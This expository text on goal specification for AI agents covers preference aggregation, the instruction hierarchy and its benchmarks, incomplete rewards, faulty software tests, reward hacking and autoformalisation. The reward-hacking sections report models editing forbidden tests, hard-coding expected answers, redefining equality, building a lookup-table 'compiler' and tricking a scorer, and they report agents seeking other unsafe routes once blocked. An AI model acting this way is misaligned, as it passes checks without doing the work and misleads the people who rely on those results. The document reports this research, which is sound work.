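An agent that keeps the strict order but ignores small differences can end up with no best option. Suppose disturbance comes first, but a difference of less than 1.5 seconds doesn't count. The detour then beats waiting, because the one-second difference in disturbance doesn't count and the detour is much faster. The corridor beats the detour for the same reason. But waiting beats the corridor, because a two-second difference does count, so the preferences form a cycle. A fixed allowance, which scores any disturbance of up to two seconds as 0,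 avoids the cycle but brings back a sharp threshold.

Uncertainty gives lower-ranked rules even less influence under a strict order. If the top rule is to minimize the probability of disturbing someone, and the robot estimates that probability to several decimal places, two routes almost never tie, so lateness hardly ever affects the choice.

A designer can combine the methods by giving strict priority to avoiding serious disturbances, such as interrupting an interview, and weighing ordinary ones against lateness. This seems the most sensible arrangement for the office, because the agent then won't interrupt an interview to deliver coffee on time, or delay the coffee until evening to keep someone from glancing up from a desk. The designer still has to decide which disturbances count as serious.

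### Combining what several people want

When two people can both give a robot orders, ranking one above the other settles every disagreement in favour of the same person. If both should count, the robot has to combine their preferences. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the combination must be a weighted sum of their utilities if two conditions hold. First, each person's preferences and the combined preferences must satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Second, the combination must satisfy *Pareto indifference*, meaning that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preferences rank them equally. Pareto indifference does not rule out a negative weight for someone with malicious wishes.

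*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that a weighted sum goes wrong when people discount the future at different rates. Its example concerns one person's wishes to work and to play, but the same numbers can describe two colleagues. Each day the robot has time for one extra job. Sam gets 0.5 points from a day of errands and has a discount factor of 0.5, so he cares mostly about today. Dana gets 0.3 points from a day of sorting the storeroom and has a discount factor of 0.9.

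| Plan | Sam | Dana | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| errands every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| storeroom every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| errands today, then the storeroom every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| errands for two days, then the storeroom every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The robot runs errands today and plans to start on the storeroom tomorrow. The next day it repeats the calculation and puts off the storeroom again. It ends up running errands every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

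To rule this out, Pitis adds *dynamic consistency*, which requires that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. He proves that no method of combining preferences can satisfy both this axiom and Harsanyi's conditions for all possible preferences if it must also give everyone some influence and ignore the past. Roughly, there are two prospects between which Sam is indifferent and Dana isn't. Only Dana's preference then affects the combined one, so the combination has to discount the future as she does. Swapping their roles shows that it also has to discount as Sam does, which is impossible if their rates differ.

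Letting the weights depend on the past fixes this. After each step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. Sam's and Dana's weights both start at 1, and after a day Sam's is 0.5 and Dana's is 0.9. Starting on the storeroom on the second day is now worth 2.70, while running errands for another day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the robot keeps to its plan. It has to remember only one extra number per person.

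After ten days, Sam's weight is less than 0.3% of Dana's, and he may object, since he wants his errands done as much as ever. Pitis acknowledges a similar problem, which is that full consistency lets the first day's preferences control all later ones. He proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually replaces old weights with current ones, giving up a little consistency so that later preferences count. The axioms don't determine how fast the old weights should fade, which is a question about fairness.

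### The instruction hierarchy in language models

A language model that works as an agent receives instructions from several sources in one stream of text. The application's developer writes a *system message*, the user makes requests, and tools return web pages and documents that may also contain instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes training models to rank the system message above the user's requests, and the user's requests above tool results.

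A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranking ones. If the developer has set up a model to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should do so. If the user tells it to become a gardening assistant, it should ignore the instruction or, if it can't continue without complying, refuse. Wallace and colleagues assumed that instructions on web pages and in tool results are never consistent with higher-ranking ones. An office robot trained on this assumption would ignore a note on the coffee machine that ordered all robots back to their charging stations.

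"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained to decide when to comply. Requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" were split into parts and placed at different levels of authority, and the model was trained to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When lower-level instructions conflicted with higher-level ones, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level ones. The trained model resisted manipulation much better but sometimes refused harmless requests.

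Unlike a rulebook, which ranks rules by their content, this hierarchy ranks them by who gave them. The manager's "never interrupt a call" therefore overrides Dana's "come in, I'm only on hold", even though the ban probably exists for her benefit. A trained model also only tends to follow the ranking, so one has to test how often it does.

### Tests of the hierarchy

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one task, the system message asks for the verbs in a text, and the user's message asks for a translation into Spanish. GPT-4o averaged 91.9 out of 100 when it received everything as a single request, and 70.0 when the instructions conflicted. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 92.3 to 14.0. The best open model, Qwen-2 72B, scored 47.8 under conflict.

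The scoring discourages models from asking for clarification, because asking treats both instructions as equally important. That makes sense for a test of whether models follow a ranking of instructions. But the office robot's best response could be to ask, "Dana, may I come in during your call?"

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on simpler conflicts, such as a system message that requires at least ten sentences and a user who asks for fewer than five. It combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts, each in both directions, for 1,200 test cases. The models complied 75% to 91% of the time when given a single constraint, but under conflict they followed only the system message in 10% to 46% of cases on average. GPT-4o mini did slightly better than the larger GPT-4o. In the basic setup, the models pointed out the conflict in at most 20% of their answers,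 and one almost never did.

Newer models do much better on conflicts between two levels. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 2,688 scenarios five times on each of 32 model configurations. They work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security. The table shows how often models kept to the higher-ranking instruction:

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
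| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's results show that a model can put the developer above the user and still follow instructions in a document. An instruction's type and wording also affect its authority, although in a strict hierarchy only its source should. When the system message banned a single tool, models obeyed it 89.5% of the time on average, but only 53.2% of the time when it banned all tools. Adding a clause telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance with system messages from 78.3% to 93.2%.

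Some models don't follow the ranking at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some favour the system message, some favour the user, and others favour neither. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and the researchers could use a signal inside the model to predict which instruction it would follow. When they altered this signal, the model followed the system message 53% of the time, up from 13%, though they tested this on only four conflicts.

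A real agent may face more than two or three levels of instruction, such as company policy, a team's rules, a manager, a user and several documents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 tasks in which each competing instruction carried a number for its rank, with up to 12 ranks per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 42.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%.

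These scores are low partly because a model passed only if it satisfied every winning instruction. The coding tasks had six winners on average, so a model with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each one would pass only about 53% of the tasks. Conflict also made the tasks harder. With the number of winning instructions held fixed, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points when the tasks went from 6 ranks without conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts. Changing the rank numbers slightly, without changing their order, changed the result between pass and fail in up to 17% of coding tasks, depending on the model. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% with none to 60.9% at the highest setting.

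The researchers used an ordinary program, which can compare 12 numbers without error, to work out which instructions should take priority. This worked because they had already grouped the instructions that conflict with each other, such as different rules for indenting code. In the office example, someone or something first has to notice that "be there before ten" and "don't interrupt calls" conflict this morning.

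## What happens when an agent optimises an incomplete specification?

An agent that optimises an incomplete specification may sacrifice anything the specification leaves out, because losing it does not lower the agent's score. Suppose a designer requires that a cup of coffee at 60°C or above be on Dana's desk by ten o'clock, and that the robot never make a noise above 50 decibels. The robot meets every condition by taking a full cup from Sam's desk and delivering it quietly at 9:50.

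The specification's numbers are exact and the robot met them, but the designer forgot that Sam would want to keep his coffee. Researchers call such a specification incomplete because it leaves out something that matters. It is also unsound by the definitions of Dai and colleagues, since it allows behaviour that nobody intended. Vagueness is a different problem, because the designer could see that "hot" was vague and pick a number.

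### A reward function without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known example. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects the terrain to be only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages walking on grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward function does not account for.

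Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes three steps, one of them over lava, and scores −3. A dirt path around the lava takes five steps and scores −5, so the robot crosses the lava. Alice never decided that lava was harmless, but omitting a penalty for lava from the reward function has the same effect. The outcome can be even less predictable if the robot recognises terrain with a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets. The classifier has to give lava one of those labels, so the score could be almost anything.

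Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, rather than as its definition. Alice chose her reward function because it led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. None of those places had lava, so adding a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore consider both versions equally well supported.

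In their model, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward function depends on how well it works in the training environment:

*P*(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *v*)

Here *v* is the expected value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and *β* is how good the robot assumes the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. A route's value is a weighted sum of what the robot encounters on it, and in training it encounters no lava. The true weight of lava is therefore always multiplied by zero, so the robot learns nothing about it from Alice's choice and remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

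Suppose the robot considers three values for a square of lava equally likely:

| Points for lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −5 |
| 0 | −3 | −5 |
| +10 | +7 | −5 |
| Average | −3 | −5 |
| Worst case | −13 | −5 |

A robot that maximises the average reward still crosses the lava, despite having an estimate of its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. This also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things Alice would like, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem.

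They tested the method on simulated maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava better than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels, which made it harder to judge how uncertain to be.

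### What the repair assumes

The method works only if the robot has a record of the situations the designer had in mind. Alice's robot has one in its training maps, but nobody has recorded which mornings the speaker pictured when she asked for Dana's coffee.

The true reward also has to be among those the robot considers, and the robot has to be able to perceive the differences that affect that reward. If its sensors can't distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, it can't become cautious about wet floors.

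The model also assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with people to future work, and there are reasons to doubt this assumption. Serena Booth and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers who adjust a reward until one learning algorithm behaves well may end up with a reward that suits the algorithm better than the task. Designers can also go wrong by judging each step separately, because an agent maximises the total. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each step towards Dana's office and none for a step away, and the task ends on delivery. Delivering after ten steps earns 10 points, but pacing back and forth for 100 steps earns 50. Each point looks sensible by itself, but a robot that treats this reward as good evidence of what the designer wants will draw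 the wrong conclusions.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

Lava was a surprise in a new environment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that an incomplete reward can do harm even without surprises. Their model has four parts:

- A person values *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
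- The robot's reward rises with *J* of these attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and ignores the others.
- The robot keeps increasing its reward as far as it can.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

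Suppose the site starts with a lot of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The reward rises with each row of the table. The total value rises at first, so the designers would have good reason to think the system works, but it later falls below its starting level.

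Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot settles in a final state, every attribute left out of its reward is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and earn more reward.

In the table this costs only about 2 points, because the attributes can't fall below zero. The main theorem says when the loss can be as large as you like. There are two conditions:

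- For any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one attribute outside the reward can fall far enough.

The proof starts by choosing any level of value, however low. Among the possible states at or above that level, one gives the robot the highest reward. From there, the robot can still gain reward by lowering an attribute omitted from its reward function and raising one that is included. The resulting state must be below the chosen level, because it has more reward than any state at or above it. As the robot keeps increasing its reward, it eventually exceeds the highest reward possible at or above the level, and value then stays below the level. This holds for any optimisation method, and a better optimiser reaches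 that point sooner.

Diminishing returns are a common way to meet the condition about bounded sets. The thousandth unit of revenue adds less value than the first, but earning it takes at least as much attention away from everything else.

This theorem seems not to apply to a single coffee delivery if the reward stops growing when the cup is on the desk. If the designer instead rewards the robot for the *probability* of arriving before ten, the robot can nearly always raise that probability a little, for instance by leaving earlier, keeping colleagues out of the corridor or holding the lift all morning. The losses would still have a limit, but the robot would have a reason to keep taking such precautions long after a person would have stopped.

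### Three remedies

The same paper proves that changes to the model can prevent the loss. The simplest is for the robot to leave every attribute outside its reward unchanged, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. In the website example, however, the robot can't gain anything this way, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units and the site already makes the best use of the other 2. It is also hard to make a robot leave things unchanged when nobody has listed them.

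Another remedy is for a person to check the world at regular intervals and then switch the robot off or give it a new reward. If the robot can behave arbitrarily badly between checks, it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Under these assumptions, each round brings an improvement if the person always rewards the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the table, the person should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop the robot.

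Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the person rewards the attribute that currently matters most and the one that matters least, and the robot holds the others fixed. On the website, the first round could trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, and the second could do the same with well-being and engagement, bringing the total to 20, the highest possible.

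These proofs support checking on an agent, but the person who checks has to know how much each attribute matters in the current state, including those that were too hard to measure. The remedies also don't help Alice if she doesn't recognise the danger of lava before the robot reaches it.

### Why human contracts work anyway

People also give each other incomplete instructions. An employment contract, for example, can't state what a worker should do in every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare why contracts and reward functions have gaps. Nobody can think of every case, as in the qualification problem, and writing more terms takes effort. A court can't enforce a term it can't check, just as a designer can't reward something that no program can measure. People may also leave gaps in a contract or reward function because they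 plan to revise it later.

In one example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. A vase now stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, because her contract has implied terms as well as written ones. If she broke the vase, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, other people might criticise her, and she might feel ashamed.

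Social norms supply some of the terms that a contract leaves out, and courts supply others when there is a dispute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of getting AI systems to do what people want will need similar support from outside the reward function. A list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If a robot is carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares whether it breaks a vase on the way, unless the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots to predict which actions a community would condemn in the circumstances, and to count that against those actions.

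This would probably have saved Sam's coffee, since almost everyone condemns taking a colleague's cup. It seems less useful where people have no norms yet, such as how long a robot may wait silently behind someone's chair. Courts also usually fill a gap after someone has been harmed. That may be good enough when the harm is a broken vase, which money can replace, but not when the harm comes from lava.

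Economists have also found that it can be better to reward people less strongly for what is easy to measure. Someone who earns a lot per box may hurry and damage the walls. A smaller payment per box gives her less reason to neglect things the contract doesn't mention. Similarly, the total value in the website example was highest when the robot was only partway to its maximum reward.

### Software tests as specifications

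A software test is a small formal specification. It runs a program on a given input and checks the output, with no room for interpretation. A set of tests accepts any program that passes them all. For the coffee delivery, a test might check whether a sensor on Dana's desk registers 300 grams before ten o'clock. The agent could pass by putting a paperweight of that weight on the sensor, but it would fail if it handed Dana the cup instead.

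Good evidence of such faults comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used to measure their models. In each one, a model gets a description of a fault in a piece of software and has to repair it, and tests that it can't see decide whether it succeeded. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

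- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem's tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single error, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The engineers looked only at problems that a model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower than 59.4%. But they found 82 faulty problems among the 138 they checked, which means at least 16% of all 500 are faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated only 5% to 10%. Three experts had checked every problem before the set came out, so even careful review can miss faults.

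Some models passed such tests anyway. One problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's published release notes, so a pass on this problem partly measures what was in a model's training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and that engineers found 249 in a separate review. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The figures measure slightly different things because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let an incomplete repair pass. Its engineers chose this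 as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

Tests that accept bad work are harder to notice than tests that reject correct work, because a model's failure tends to draw attention to the test, while a pass looks like success.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Software maintainers can help identify requirements that the tests leave out. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs written by AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had adopted. Some rejected repairs didn't fix the fault or broke other code, while others were badly written.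 People want readable code, but the tests don't measure it. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer usually can.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 large programming tasks. The written descriptions required features to work together, but the tests the agents could see covered only individual features. Hidden tests covered the combinations. In one run, an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. Its "compiler" only looked up those results, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

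The same run had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler. More optimisation made the result worse, much as in the website example.

Such tricks were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", but *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't prove reward hacking, because the agent may have tried to build a working database and failed. Someone who sees only the visible tests can't tell which happened, since the score is perfect in both cases.

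Showing the agents more tests can narrow the gap, but not on every task. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. They suggest that more tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

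Agents may also target the scoring itself. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had put days of work into tricking an evaluation's scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models satisfy the tests instead of doing the task. It changed the tests to contradict the written description and told the models to follow the description. A solution that follows the description always fails such a test, so a pass shows that the model departed from the description to satisfy the test. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of a similar set based on shorter problems. Some models edited the tests although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned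 the expected answer, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

On one set of short problems, GPT-5 passed up to 92% of the impossible tests under looser instructions, but 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any test that contradicted the description. On the harder tasks, an option to hand the problem to a person reduced GPT-5's pass rate on impossible tests from 54% to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then also solved fewer ordinary tasks. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

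## Do language models remove the need for formal specification?

Language models can write formal specifications, but someone still has to check that each specification matches the intended task. Models can also act on an instruction directly, without a formal specification. This works better when the wording is vague, but the task then has no exact meaning against which to prove the agent's behavior correct.

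The office robot could use a language model to translate "don't disturb anyone" into a rule for a solver, or to decide directly from the sentence, moment by moment, where the robot should go.

### From instructions to policy code

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline that uses autoformalisation (automatic translation into a formal language) to control agents. They work for Sondera, a company that develops such controls. Their pipeline writes policies in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for specifying who may do what. For the office, a Cedar policy might look like this:

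```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"EnterRoom", resource)
when { resource.callInProgress };
```

The policy forbids everyone from entering a room during a call. The pipeline would produce it in five steps:

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and lists what a policy can mention. The policy above works only if rooms have a property called "callInProgress".
2. A language model (Gemini 3 Pro in the tests) reads this list, the agent's instructions and any policy documents, and writes candidate policies.
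3. An ordinary program looks for syntax errors, undeclared properties, contradictions and policies that can never have any effect. It sends errors back to the model for another attempt.
4. Another language model compares the policies with the original wording.
5. Once the policies pass, a separate program checks each action the agent attempts and blocks the forbidden ones. If this program breaks down, it blocks everything.

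An ordinary program makes the final decision, so nobody can persuade it to make an exception, and a malicious web page that fools the agent doesn't affect the program. But the program enforces the policy as written, even if the policy is wrong. If the model had put a "not" before "resource.callInProgress", the robot could enter a room only during a call. The syntax would still be correct, the property would exist and there would be no contradictions, so only the second language model could catch the mistake.

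Cedar also keeps no record of earlier actions. It can't enforce "don't knock twice" unless another program remembers the first knock.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on agents that work with medical records. Another research group had a policy of 88 rules in ordinary language and had programmed 23 of them by hand. The pipeline automatically covered more than 23. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many the new policies would have stopped. Among the recordings of ordinary tasks, 259 included an attempt to change a record, and the policies blocked 253 of these.

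Mondl and colleagues treat this as evidence of strong enforcement, but it could also mean that the policies would stop the agent from doing its job. A policy that forbade all changes would have scored 100%. The two rules that blocked the most actions required the agent to restate who the patient was and to get confirmation before changing a record. Because the test used recordings, it doesn't show whether a live agent, once blocked, would have asked for confirmation and carried on.

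### Blocking an action doesn't complete the task

An agent may also respond to a blocked action by trying another unsafe one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, a robot that may not enter Dana's office during her call might send a colleague in with the cup.

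This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs to be replicated. They give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating. Their own review has gaps too. When they repeated the search in September 2026 to check their selection, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten relevant ones that the original search should have found.

### How accurate are the translations?

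The review's best-known figure is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, the planning language, were semantically correct on one benchmark. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Velez and colleagues, 2024) reported the lower number for GPT-4o. About 96% of that model's PDDL files had valid syntax and about 94% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. In roughly seven cases out of ten, a planner could therefore have returned a correct plan for the wrong task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about present models.

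Newer models do much better, though how much better is hard to measure. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming tasks. For each task, an agent reads a description and writes a specification in Lean. It then has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference that a person wrote. The table counts a task as a success if either of two attempts succeeded:

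| Model | Defensible reading of the description | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% |

Most of the gap between the columns comes from the references. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and that 13 more descriptions had another valid reading. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 faulty tasks.

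The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents themselves judged which readings were defensible, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude's work. The tasks also come from a well-known 2021 set of exercises, with 161 published examples that the models have probably seen in training. Ordinary requests, such as one for coffee, don't have a comparable set of examples.

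Even with a sound reference, a correct translation can fail the equivalence test. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out every acceptable reading of 105 difficult tasks, it produced 290 specifications. Only 15 of them, covering 11 tasks, matched the reference. Equivalence can also be worthless. If two specifications both contradict themselves, nothing satisfies either one, so they are equivalent and pass.

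### What the symbols mean

A formula can't capture a sentence's meaning until someone defines the formula's symbols. The formula □¬*disturbing* doesn't specify what counts as disturbing, and renaming *disturbing* to *P* leaves the logic unchanged. Two language models could write this same formula even if only one of them classified a knock as disturbing.

In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues argue that a full translation includes an *ontology*: the symbols, their meanings in ordinary language, and background facts about them. Most systems produce only the formula. Brunello and colleagues found no work that explicitly evaluates whether the chosen symbols are good.

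One of their examples is "every student passed some exam". A translator can treat "passed some exam" as a single property of a student, or use a relation between a student and an exam. Both formulas are correct, but only the relation can later record which exam someone passed. In the office, the single fact Disturbed is enough for "don't disturb anyone". If the next instruction is "don't disturb Sam before noon", the specification must also represent who was disturbed and when.

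### Ways to check a translation

One check is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, do this clause by clause. In their example, the original sentence is that after a program inserts an element into a list at a valid index (position), the list holds the new element at that index.

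One candidate formula required the index to be less than the length of the list, which excludes inserting at the end. Its translation back into English included the phrase "less than the list size". A language model detected the missing case and scored the candidate 0.525 out of 1, below the cutoff of 0.6. Another candidate scored 1, although it crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no object". Its translation had omitted the relevant detail, and only running the formula on test inputs revealed the problem.

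Liu and colleagues then keep two candidate formulas, the best one that the program satisfies and the best one that it violates. They keep the second because the program may have a bug and the formula it violates may be the right one. The tool finds a case where the two differ, here inserting null, and asks the user what should happen. With a fairly small model, the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. The tests replaced the user with a program that had the right formula, so the results don't account for people misunderstanding questions or getting tired of answering them.

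Voting among several translations is less reliable, because a model often repeats the same mistake. For the earlier exercise about the last drop in a list, Dai and colleagues sampled 30 translations. The most common formula appeared eight times and was wrong, while the correct one appeared five times.

One method reduces this problem by having the model write the specification in two specially built languages. Both can express the correct specification, but the model has to construct it differently in each. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The accepted specifications rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on one set of exercises and 96.2% on another, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative. These figures cover only specifications that also accepted the known correct solutions. If the model misunderstands the English sentence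 before writing either version, both may still describe the same wrong task.

### Between a stronger and a weaker formula

A designer may not need an exact translation of an instruction. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, look for two formulas, one at least as strict as the intended meaning and one at most as strict. A program can safely enforce the strict formula, called a sound specification, because everything it allows is acceptable. Someone who relies on the instruction being followed can safely assume the loose formula, called a complete specification, because everything acceptable satisfies it.

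Their example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes four readings of what every request needs:

- mutual TLS (the two computers show each other certificates) and a signed token that authorises payments
- mutual TLS and an approved network address
- mutual TLS
- any valid credentials, such as a password-like key

A solver works out that each of the first two rules implies the third, and that the third implies the fourth. To find the loosest safe rule, the program starts from a strict one and tries to relax it. It asks a language model whether it would be acceptable to let in requests that have mutual TLS but no payment token, which is a narrower question than whether "mutual TLS" is a good translation. If industry rules require proof of authorisation for each payment, the answer is no, and the program keeps the stricter rule.

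The search for the strictest rule that the sentence guarantees goes in the opposite direction. If it stops at "any valid credentials", the unresolved cases are the systems where every request has some valid credentials but not every request has both mutual TLS and a token. The designer can then ask about only those systems.

If the language model wrongly rejects a relaxation, the rule is stricter than necessary but still safe. The rule can allow something unacceptable only if the model wrongly approves one. This holds however poor the original list of readings is, though a poor list may produce a useless rule, such as one that keeps the robot in the kitchen all day.

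Acar and Goldweber, who work on this at Amazon Web Services, tested the method on the company's security rules. In 20 cases that experts judged, it always chose a safe formula, though a sample this small is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. A majority vote chose an unsafe formula in 25% of those cases. When they asked the same model about each formula as a whole, 25% of the results were unsafe, and in another 30% the model rejected every formula. In 152 further cases, they found at least three unsafe choices by the method, so the model does sometimes answer yes when it should answer no.

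### Is faithful translation impossible?

In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argued that no AI can translate mathematical text faithfully in general. Their argument uses definitions that might not refer to anything:

1. A textbook lists polynomials and picks one of them. It defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation with that polynomial has no solution in whole numbers.
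2. It defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.
3. The remark is trivial if *n* exists. If the equation has a solution for every whole number, then *n* doesn't exist and the remark is about nothing.
4. A faithful translator must therefore translate the remark when *n* exists and decline when it doesn't.
5. No program can tell these cases apart for every polynomial on the list. This would be true even if it could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops.

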